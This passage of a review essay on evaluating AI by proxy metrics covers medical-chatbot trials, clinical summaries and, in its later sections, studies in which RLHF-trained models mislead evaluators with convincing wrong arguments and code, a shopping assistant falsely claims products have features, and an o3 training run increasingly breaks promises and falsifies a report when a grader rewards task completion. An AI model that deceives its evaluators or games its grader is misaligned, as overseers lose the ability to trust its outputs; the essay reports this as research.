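There is also no figure for random trading. It would be below 50%, because a small price change counts as wrong for both buyers and sellers. If most stocks opened higher that month, buying almost anything after a closing report would have worked. The models' training data may also have included what happened next. A sample report mentions protests over a police killing in Minnesota and new US restrictions on Huawei, which places it in mid-2020, well before the developers trained these models.

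All the investors in the experiment traded alone, and the paper reports no significance tests. Yet the abstract states that teams of humans and models significantly outperformed individuals.

Huang and colleagues recommend models as standard test investors because a model can repeat its decisions exactly, whereas people vary. But repeatability doesn't help if the model ranks texts differently from the people it represents. In their results, an evaluator who relied on the models would have chosen the journalists' closing reports, but all three people did better with GPT-4o's reports on the same companies. The calibrated network in the MRI resolution test likewise missed much of the benefit that people got from the U-Net.

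### Graphs and summaries for neonatal staff

Experiments in a neonatal intensive care unit in Edinburgh had a better-defined decision. Monitors there record a baby's heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen, and display them as graphs. In *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words* (2008), van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues tested whether written summaries would lead to better care. They showed 35 doctors and nurses 24 recordings from former patients, each about 45 minutes long. Each person saw eight recordings as graphs, eight as summaries by experts and eight as summaries by a program called BT-45. The summaries described the data without offering a diagnosis.

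The staff had three minutes to choose from 18 actions, including doing nothing. Experts had decided beforehand which actions were appropriate, harmful or neutral in each case, and the score was

share of the appropriate actions chosen − share of the inappropriate actions chosen

If two actions were appropriate and 13 were inappropriate, someone who chose one appropriate action and two inappropriate ones would score 1/2 − 2/13 = 0.35.

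| Format | Average score | Time to first appropriate action |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 0.33 | 73 seconds |
| Expert summary | 0.39 | 77 seconds |
| BT-45 summary | 0.34 | 79 seconds |

The overall difference in scores was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), but the expert summaries did significantly better than either alternative in direct comparisons. The times did not differ significantly. BT-45 did about as well as the graphs the staff used every day, although a study of this size could miss a small difference.

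One weakness is that the three clinicians who wrote the expert summaries also decided which actions were appropriate. They avoided clinical interpretation, and a computer scientist checked the texts for it, but they may still have emphasised the details that led them to their own answers.

Much the same team had compared graphs with expert summaries in a 2005 experiment with 40 staff. Again the staff chose more of the appropriate actions after reading text, and this remained true when van der Meulen and colleagues rescored the old data to penalise inappropriate actions. Yet most participants said they preferred the graphs, so a hospital that chose its display by asking them would have picked the format that led to worse decisions. Familiarity may explain the preference, since the ward already used similar graphs. The researchers did not formally ask about preferences in the later experiment,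 so the evidence that staff preferred the less effective format comes from the 2005 experiment alone.

Two summaries in Gatt and Portet (2009), *Text content and task performance*, suggest why the experts' texts were more useful. The expert summary explains that blood oxygen fell to 80% as staff took a sensor off the baby to move it, and was back at 100% within five minutes. The BT-45 summary reports a rapid fall to 79% but mentions neither the sensor nor the recovery, so a reader could easily mistake the fall for a breathing problem.

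*Textual Properties and Task Based Evaluation*, a later paper by Gatt and Portet, tested whether ROUGE could predict which BT-45 summaries led to good decisions. They used the expert summaries as references and left out three cases in which the best action was to do nothing. The correlation with the decision score was 0.33 for ROUGE-4 and −0.03 for ROUGE-SU. Neither was significant, but with 21 cases a correlation has to reach about 0.43 to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship.

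They also built a measure of relevance from medical knowledge. It links each event in a text to a body system, such as breathing, and then to the actions that concern the same system. Alarming events and routine actions get more weight. A text's relevance is the share of the total weight that falls on appropriate actions. Relevance correlated with the proportion of a reader's chosen actions that were appropriate (0.60 for expert texts and 0.70 for BT-45's). But it did not correlate significantly with the overall score, and calculating it requires knowing the appropriate actions in advance. BT-45 summaries that mentioned more events tended to lead to worse decisions.

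### Where overlap and ratings follow use

Overlap scores can work well when the task is to recover facts. Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, gave graduate students news articles or summaries of them and measured their performance on three tasks: answering questions, assigning topics, and judging how similar two articles were. The summaries came from human writers and eight computer systems. Across the eight systems, BLEU and three versions of ROUGE had these correlations with the students' performance:

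| Task | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Answering questions | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Assigning topics | 0.21 to 0.56 |
| Judging similarity | −0.08 to 0.48 |

Some of the questions came from the reference summaries, which favours systems that copy their content. But the correlations were still 0.83 to 0.95 for questions written from the full articles. A summary that shares many words with the reference is likely to contain the names, dates and numbers needed to answer questions. Assigning a topic requires only the gist, and GPT-3's more general summaries came second of the ten text types for that task but second from last for answering questions. The correlations were much lower for individual summaries than for whole systems. A developer could therefore use ROUGE to choose a system for question answering, but not to check whether a particular summary is safe to rely on.

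How useful the summaries were to the students also depended on the task. Summaries cut the time for assigning topics from 73 to 30 seconds with no loss of accuracy. When the students answered questions about the full article, summaries saved a similar share of the time, but the proportion of exactly correct answers fell from 51% to 24%.

Ratings can follow decisions too. In *Beyond Turing Test*, Takayanagi, Takamura and colleagues (2024) asked eight finance students and five experts to predict whether a company's stock would rise or fall in the three days after an earnings call. Participants made a prediction after reading a neutral summary, and could change it after reading an analysis by GPT-4 or a professional analyst that argued for one side.

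| | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of GPT-4's texts (1 to 5) | 4.06–4.20 | 2.84–3.06 |
| Usefulness of analysts' texts | 3.43 | 3.65 |
| Changed prediction after GPT-4's text | 31.3% | 24.7% |
| Changed prediction after analyst's text | 25.0% | 28.3% |
| Accuracy before the analysis | 61.2% | 61.3% |
| Accuracy after the analysis | 45.8% | 44.7% |

Each group changed its predictions more often after reading the kind of text it rated higher. Takayanagi and colleagues call this correlation high, but it is based on a few group averages, and individual raters agreed poorly about usefulness. Ratings were also higher for texts that influenced readers more, yet readers' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points. As with the farmers, changing a decision does not necessarily improve it, so developers who train models on such ratings may be rewarding them for being persuasive.

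The fall in accuracy probably overstates the harm from ordinary reports. The researchers told GPT-4 which side to argue and sometimes asked it to write as a promoter. They also kept only the 75 of 234 cases in which an analysis had changed a forecasting program's prediction, which favours persuasive texts.

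## Medical chatbots and the people who consult them

The investors and nurses in those experiments read finished texts. Someone who asks a chatbot about stomach pain writes half of the conversation, so the answer depends on what that person thinks to mention. A test that gives the chatbot a complete description of the case doesn't measure the effect of what people leave out.

Chatbots built on large language models get high marks on medical licensing exams, and millions of people ask them about symptoms. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults that tested whether consulting them leads to better decisions.

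### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action. The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, an emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen these answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain.

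Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose one of the five options and named every condition they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web) or to a control group whose members could use any source they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

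| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition to the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group was significantly more likely than the chatbot users to name a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

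The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. Participants chose correctly about 43% of the time overall, and no chatbot group reached 44.2%. With 600 responses per group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 6 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

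In a survey afterwards, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes. A developer who judged GPT-4o by these answers would have concluded that it had helped its users.

### Where the right answer was lost

On average, the three models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they read the whole scenario, but in only 69% when they talked to a participant. The participants named one in their own answers in under 34.5% of cases.

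To explain the first drop, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

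The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) includes two conversations about the headache scenario that show how much wording can matter. One participant told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room. The other participant described the same symptoms but said the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told this person to go to the emergency room.

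Bean and colleagues present the pair as an example of inconsistency. The second participant did add an important fact, that the headache came on suddenly, which is typical of a bleed. But a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can be signs of meningitis even without a sudden onset, and GPT-4o's first reply neither mentioned this nor asked how the headache had started.

The models also made mistakes that had little to do with missing information. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details. In another, a model recommended calling both a partial US phone number and Australia's emergency number. Some participants corrected a model. Llama 3 at first misread the symptoms of renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, but the participant redirected the conversation and reached the right conclusion.

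*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, attributes the trial's poor results largely to incomplete or misleading information from users. This seems to be at most half of the explanation, because the first drop was about 26 percentage points and the second, which came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, was at least 34. Vague descriptions may still have contributed to the second drop if they led the model to bury the right condition among wrong ones.

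The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random. Two participants seem to have judged the advice by how human or confident the model sounded. Another held back information to test the model's suggestions.

The fall from 95% to under 34.5%, the trial's most striking result, exaggerates the damage to people's decisions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones. This favored longer lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. Naming the condition is also less important than choosing the right service. The models alone chose the right service in 56.3% of cases, so even participants who gave the model every detail and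 followed its advice exactly would have chosen wrongly almost half the time.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. The first was MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, from which they selected 236 about the conditions in their scenarios. They compared each model's score with the results of the people who had used it. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer in the matching scenario.

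The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the human results. An exam question provides the necessary facts and a short list of possible answers. It doesn't test whether a model can get those facts from a worried person or explain which of three possible conditions matters most. Noise may explain some of the lack of correlation, because the headache scenario had only ten matching questions and the tinnitus scenario only six.

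The second test replaced the participants with simulated patients. Bean and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and had it consult one of the three chatbots before answering the same two questions. They ran ten conversations for each scenario and chatbot.

The simulated patients chose the right course of action in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, both well above the human results. They also varied much less than real people, who often disagreed with one another when given the same scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

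The simulated patients' results were also a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find hard. For the course of action, the regression slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. A slope of 0.33 means that if simulated patients did 30 percentage points better on one scenario than on another, real people did only about 10 points better on average. For naming conditions, the slopes were close to zero or negative. These estimates are imprecise because each is based on ten scenarios.

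The simulated patient is a model observer, like the calibrated network in the MRI study, and Bean and colleagues' prompt did little to make it behave like a person. They told it to use everyday language and short messages, but not to forget a symptom, leave out the important one or ignore advice. Other simulated patients might do better. The trial also couldn't establish whether testing with simulated patients would identify the best of the three chatbots, because people's results with the three were so similar.

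Researchers have since built ways to check simulated users against real ones. *SimulatorArena* (2025) provides 909 real conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) offers a framework for comparing real and simulated conversations, and researchers could adapt it to health care.

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) looks at a related use of simulation in two trials of ways to encourage vaccination. Language models could rank participants when they had suitable information about them, but this made the trial estimates only slightly more precise, and ordinary statistical modelling improved precision at least as much. The human results were too imprecise to show whether the simulations reproduced or understated the interventions' effects. The paper also cites growing evidence that training a model to be a good assistant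 makes its imitations of people less diverse, which may explain why the simulated patients agreed with each other so often.

### Newer models, real symptoms and tools built for triage

One objection to the trial is that it tested old models. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company had phased out the model used in the trial, and that its current models were significantly better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably do better on medical benchmarks, but they consider it unclear whether this will help users, because the models they tested could already name a relevant condition.

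There is good evidence that follow-up questions help with the first drop. Breda and colleagues randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Among participants who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, each interviewing version was significantly more likely than the user-led one to have that diagnosis among its top five. Versions that chose their own questions were about as accurate (72%) as those that followed a standard medical history (78%).

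This study also partly answers the objection that the Oxford participants were only acting. People in pain can check where it hurts when a chatbot asks, and they have more reason to answer carefully, though they may also be frightened. Breda and colleagues measured the accuracy of the chatbot's list rather than what people did after reading it, so the study doesn't show whether better interviews also reduce the second drop.

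A newer model may still give poor advice about where to go for care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested how well OpenAI's dedicated health product could triage, or decide how urgently someone needs care, using 60 written cases and no human users. According to Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room*, the product was right in 93% of routine cases but recommended slower care than necessary in 51.6% of emergencies. It was right in only 35.2% of non-urgent cases and often suggested care that the person didn't need.

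Another objection is that general chatbots were not designed for triage, and some results suggest that a tool designed to assess symptoms can help. Researchers in Berlin asked 600 people in Germany to decide how urgent a written case was, showed them advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app, and then asked them to decide again. The share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but stayed about the same with ChatGPT (54.8% before and 54.2% after).

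The Berlin researchers entered the cases themselves, so incomplete descriptions by users cannot explain why ChatGPT's advice did not improve participants' overall accuracy. Participants did become more cautious after reading the advice. They recognised fewer of the cases suitable for self-care (8.1%, down from 16.3%) but more of the emergencies (90.9%, up from 68.2%). The increase for emergencies was not statistically significant, because the sample contained few of them. If the increase is real, and a missed emergency is much worse than an unnecessary appointment, the advice may have been useful even though overall accuracy did not improve.

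Some evidence from real patients is also favourable. Xi (2026), in the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of what people intended to do, and what care they sought, after using an AI symptom checker. The tool reduced their uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services. However, the study measured changes in the same people over time, which is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomised groups, since people may also change their plans because their symptoms change.

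A large trial of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek has finished, but its registry entry contains no results. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* describes how 6,360 people each read one of 48 cases, gave a first answer without help, and answered again after using either DeepSeek or a search engine. The researchers can directly measure uplift, the gain from having the tool, by comparing each person's two answers. The trial ran from April to July 2025, according to AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*.

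The study's time cutoffs could bias the comparison in DeepSeek's favor. The researchers excluded DeepSeek users who finished in under six minutes, but search-engine users only if they finished in under three. If people who rush do worse, this removes more of them from the DeepSeek group.

### What a trial adds and how long it takes

A model observer can only make mistakes that come from its design or training. In the Oxford study, a participant could hold back symptoms as a test, or trust an answer because it sounded confident, and this would affect the results even if nobody had predicted it. Randomisation makes the groups otherwise alike on average, so researchers can attribute a difference between them to the tool.

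The control group, who mostly searched the web, also provides a realistic baseline. Compared with that group, the chatbots did not measurably improve decisions, although the chatbot group's score of 43% was well above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Similarly, the AI monsoon forecasts appeared less valuable when the baseline was updated to include what farmers already knew.

The experiment was quick and inexpensive, although such trials are usually criticised as slow and costly. Bean and colleagues collected their data in under eight weeks, from August to October 2024, and paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total. Most of the delay came afterwards. The journal received the paper in May 2025 and published it in February 2026, about 16 months after the last participant finished.

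Researchers could therefore keep up with new models more easily by repeating the same trial and releasing the results quickly. Bean and colleagues have made this possible by publishing their scenarios, data and code. But developers may now train models on the published scenarios, so a repeat trial would need some new scenarios.

Trials of design changes may stay relevant for longer than trials of particular models. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* lists a trial in Lahore, Pakistan, that began recruiting 220 people in July 2026. It compares standard GPT-4o with a version that asks questions first, then sets out the possible conditions, how likely each one is and where to seek care. The questions address the first drop in the Oxford trial, and the fixed layout addresses the second. The researchers expect to finish in July 2027, when GPT-4o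 will be three years old, but any benefit from these changes could carry over to later models. Because the new version makes both changes together, the trial can't separate their effects.

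## Answers trained for human approval

In the Oxford trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although it had not measurably improved their decisions. Developers train chatbots on this kind of approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers or pick the better of two. Developers train a reward model to predict these judgements, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Approval is a proxy metric for what developers want, such as correct answers, and the reward model's score is a proxy for approval.

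A person who rates an answer decides whether to accept or reject it, usually within a few minutes. If the right answer is known, researchers can score that decision like a diagnosis. Accepting a correct answer is a hit and accepting a wrong one is a false positive, but both raise approval by the same amount.

### Accepting wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) were the first to clearly measure how RLHF changes these decisions. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem.

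Thirty-five people hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the answers about passages. They could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs for 250 questions, some produced before RLHF and some after, without knowing which were which. They earned more for correct judgements.

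Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a task-specific reward model, based on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. The other used a general reward model, based on preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers. For programming they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, evaluators had relied on about two simple tests of their own. The correlation between this reward and the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

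| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so we can estimate which answers received the extra approvals from the first two rows. Let x be the increase in wrong answers accepted and y the increase in correct answers accepted, both as a share of all answers. Approval rises by x + y. The error rate rises by x − y, because accepting a correct answer removes an error. For programming, x + y is 14.3 and x − y is 14.4, so x is about 14 points and y is about zero, which means almost all the extra approvals went to programs that didn't work.

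By the same calculation, evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose by 8.4 points with the general reward, and their acceptance of correct answers rose by 1.0 point. With the task-specific reward, acceptance of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and acceptance of correct answers fell by 4.8 points. This left evaluators with a final error rate of 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

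Carelessness doesn't explain the increase. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the passages both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it (558 seconds, compared with 540 before). The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup.

The outputs were harder to judge after RLHF. Before it, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. Wrong programs became more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one example, the RLHF model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clearer layout made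 the mistake easy to find.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true reward, which required a correct answer or a program that passed all the benchmark's tests. Correctness improved, and false positives rose much less than with the imperfect rewards, but approval rose only slightly or fell. A developer comparing models by approval would therefore have preferred the models trained on imperfect rewards, which misled people.

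### Informing a verdict and moving it

Training on an observer's verdicts also makes task-based assessment less reliable. A radiologist's diagnosis is a useful measure of an MRI scan partly because nobody has tuned the scan to produce a particular diagnosis. When a developer tunes an output to win acceptance, the tuning can raise the share of accepted answers either by giving the observer better evidence or by exploiting the observer's habits, such as trusting statistics or writing only simple tests, and that share alone can't distinguish the two.

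Scoring against known truth separates the two, because accepting a wrong answer then counts as an error. Including the observer is still important, because a correct answer is of little use to someone who has no good reason to act on it. In the question-answering control, the model learned to choose correct answers but not to explain them well, and its arguments often left evaluators unsure.

Rewarding a model only when people judge its answers accurately would leave another loophole, because the model could make its wrong answers obviously wrong. This still helps the person when a question has two options, since rejecting one answer identifies the other. But a programmer who rejects a faulty program still has no working one. The score therefore has to cover both whether the person judged the output correctly and what they end up with.

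### The missing passages

Researchers disagree about how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the question-answering model rarely had enough information to answer correctly. The program cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. According to a check with GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough to settle the question. The reward model got no passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the models learned to choose A almost every time or B almost every time. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

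They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, this time giving both it and the chatbot the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from the full passages.

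Wen's team replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check long sources either. Chandna and colleagues object that the 2024 paper never mentions this, and that the human judges in the earlier work it followed had other ways to check an argument.

The critique makes the 2024 figures a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a well-built training run. It doesn't overturn the finding that people accepted more wrong answers even when they had the whole passage. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three setups and used no human evaluators. At 72% accuracy, more than a quarter of the answers are still wrong, and the experiment does not show whether people would accept those more readily than before. Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but their result suggests that the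 incentive is much weaker when whoever supplies the reward can tell right from wrong.

### Ratings before and after a purchase

Customers often can't tell whether a chatbot's advice is right when they rate it, because they haven't seen the result. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a shopping assistant that knew the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. The customer's utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a product with the feature, it was the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid. If the televisions with the feature cost $400 and $500, buying the $500 one gives a utility of 0.8.

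When the assistant trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily but average utility fell below zero, meaning that customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. In a second version, customers rated the assistant only after buying something and learning whether it met the requirement. Satisfaction and utility then rose together, and utility ended above zero.

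An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, which the assistant can influence by exaggerating, but the assistant can't change whether the television has the feature. The main weakness is that a language model played both the customer and the rater during training and also simulated the outcomes. However, Liang and colleagues report that delayed ratings also improved utility and satisfaction in an online study with human participants.

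In *Machine Bullshit*, much the same team (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the assistant told customers that the cheapest product in each scenario had the feature they wanted. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about that feature. The table shows the results.

| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
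| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common. Before training, when the assistant claimed that the product had the feature, its information supported the claim in 73% of cases (87.5 out of 120.2). After training, this fell to 39%, barely above the 33% a customer could assume without asking.

Part of this change comes from a lower threshold for making the claim, but the claims also became worse at separating products with the feature from products without it. If the underlying scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the first and last rows imply that the AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.86. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers and found that its claims matched those beliefs less closely than before, so the model had not simply become confused about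 the facts.

### Questions without an answer key

The shopping assistant, the passages and the programs all had known answers. Developers can also get known answers from exam questions, simulations, or events whose outcomes are now known. But they also train models to give career advice, propose research plans and judge whether a message is harmful. The results of advice may take years to appear, and judgements about values may have no agreed truth to check against.

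Human ratings are least dependable on questions of value. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often make up an opinion on the spot, influenced by how a question is asked. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between two texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. When Wu corrupted half the labels used to train a reward model, choosing answers by the model's score was no better than choosing at random, yet the scores of the chosen answers kept rising.

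When nobody knows the answer, developers might look for signs of deception inside the model. Wen and colleagues tried this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The method had reached an AUC of 0.993 on a model that researchers had trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. The probe may have failed because nothing in that model corresponded to a deliberate plan to deceive. Training had simply favoured outputs that evaluators accepted.

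### Behaviour that depends on the grader

Much of today's training uses automated graders, such as programs that run tests on code. A model trained this way may behave well only because it expects the grader to reward good behaviour. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, this model acts the same as one that follows its developers' intentions, so nobody can tell them apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguishes the two by changing what the model believes the grader rewards.

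They did this by training the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. A second copy of the model gets documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

grader gap = rate of style f when the grader prefers f − rate of style f when the grader prefers the opposite

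The gap is large and positive if a model follows the grader, and negative if it follows the opposing party. The opposing party is needed because a helpful model might otherwise infer that users like whatever the grader likes. The documents describe only preferences, not how AI models behave, so the model can't just copy an example. Højmark and colleagues left the preferences out of the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

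*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* applies the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. It reports that the grader gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew between the early and late stages. Gaps between pairs of other parties changed comparatively little.

The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that demands honesty. The other set swapped the two goals. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

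| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

An evaluator who tested only the models in the bottom row would conclude that further training had made the model more honest, but the top row supports the opposite conclusion. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

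Even though the researchers could see for certain whether the model had broken its promise, the result still depended on what the model had learned about the grader. A heart scan looks the same whether or not anyone is scoring it, so a good sample of patients is enough to predict performance in the clinic. For a model like this late version of o3, an evaluator also has to vary what the model believes about the scoring.

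The method passed most of its checks. Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and the gaps usually identified the party each model was trained to please. But the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. As an independent check, they tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. Its average grader gap on one style choice was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

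The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. The versions tested also lacked the safety training that a released model gets. Training on the invented documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs, and Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and training repeatedly to get reliable results. On an unfamiliar model, a small gap could mean that the model doesn't follow the grader, or only that the training failed to instill the new beliefs.

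## Reward-model accuracy, code tests and prediction loss

When developers train a chatbot for human approval, a reward model stands in for the human raters. The surest way to judge a reward model is to train a chatbot with it and test the result, but this is slow. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, needed two days on 16 high-end chips for each experiment of this kind. Their benchmark tests the reward model on a fixed set of questions, which takes about eight minutes for a model with 8 billion parameters.

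Automatic scores replace slow checks elsewhere too. Developers run tests on AI-written code instead of asking a project's maintainers to review it. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed using a model's prediction error to decide when AI developers should hold back. Each score is a proxy metric, useful only as far as it predicts the result it replaces.

### Pairwise accuracy

The score that a reward model gives an answer is called the reward. The usual way to evaluate the reward model itself is

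pairwise accuracy = share of answer pairs in which the better answer gets the higher reward

This is the forced-choice test from the MRI studies, except that the reward model is the reader and both answers respond to the same prompt. The "better" answer may be the one people preferred or the one that is correct.

In most of RewardBench 2, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, which is harder than choosing between two. Guessing scores 25%. A model that judged 90% of pairs correctly, with independent errors, would rank the right answer above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time. The final score averages six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety.

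To test whether this score predicts training results, Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same chatbot, an early version of the open model Tulu 3. The policy, meaning the model being trained, averaged 54.1 on nine tests of knowledge and skill before this training. These are the results for eight reward models built from the same family as the policy.

| Reward model's benchmark score | Policy's score after training |
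|---|---|
| 68.5 | 59.8 |
| 68.0 | 60.4 |
| 64.9 | 59.9 |
| 60.0 | 59.5 |
| 60.0 | 60.1 |
| 59.9 | 59.6 |
| 58.9 | 60.3 |
| 55.5 | 60.7 |

The benchmark scores differ by 13 points and the policies' scores by only 1.2. The lowest-scoring reward model produced the best policy, but differences this small could easily be chance. A ninth reward model scored just 49.8 but produced a policy that scored 60.2. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of training runs, which could hide a reward model that eventually made its policy worse.

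The benchmark did identify terrible reward models. Three that the researchers deliberately trained on data with flipped preferences scored 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1 on it, and their policies scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. The correlation between benchmark score and policy score is 0.88 across all twelve reward models from the policy's family, but −0.26 without those three. The high correlation therefore depends on models that no developer would consider using, and the benchmark is little help in choosing among the others.

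### Reward models from another family

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores, from 69.5 to 72.6, produced policies that scored only 54.5 to 56.4, barely better than before training. Malik and colleagues had built these reward models on Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's own chatbot, instead of on Tulu, though both chatbots come from the same Llama base model.

Something similar happened with two reward models built on Tulu whose training prompts all came from a different collection than the policy's. They scored 65.8 and 67.1 on the benchmark, and their policies reached 58.5 and 57.0.

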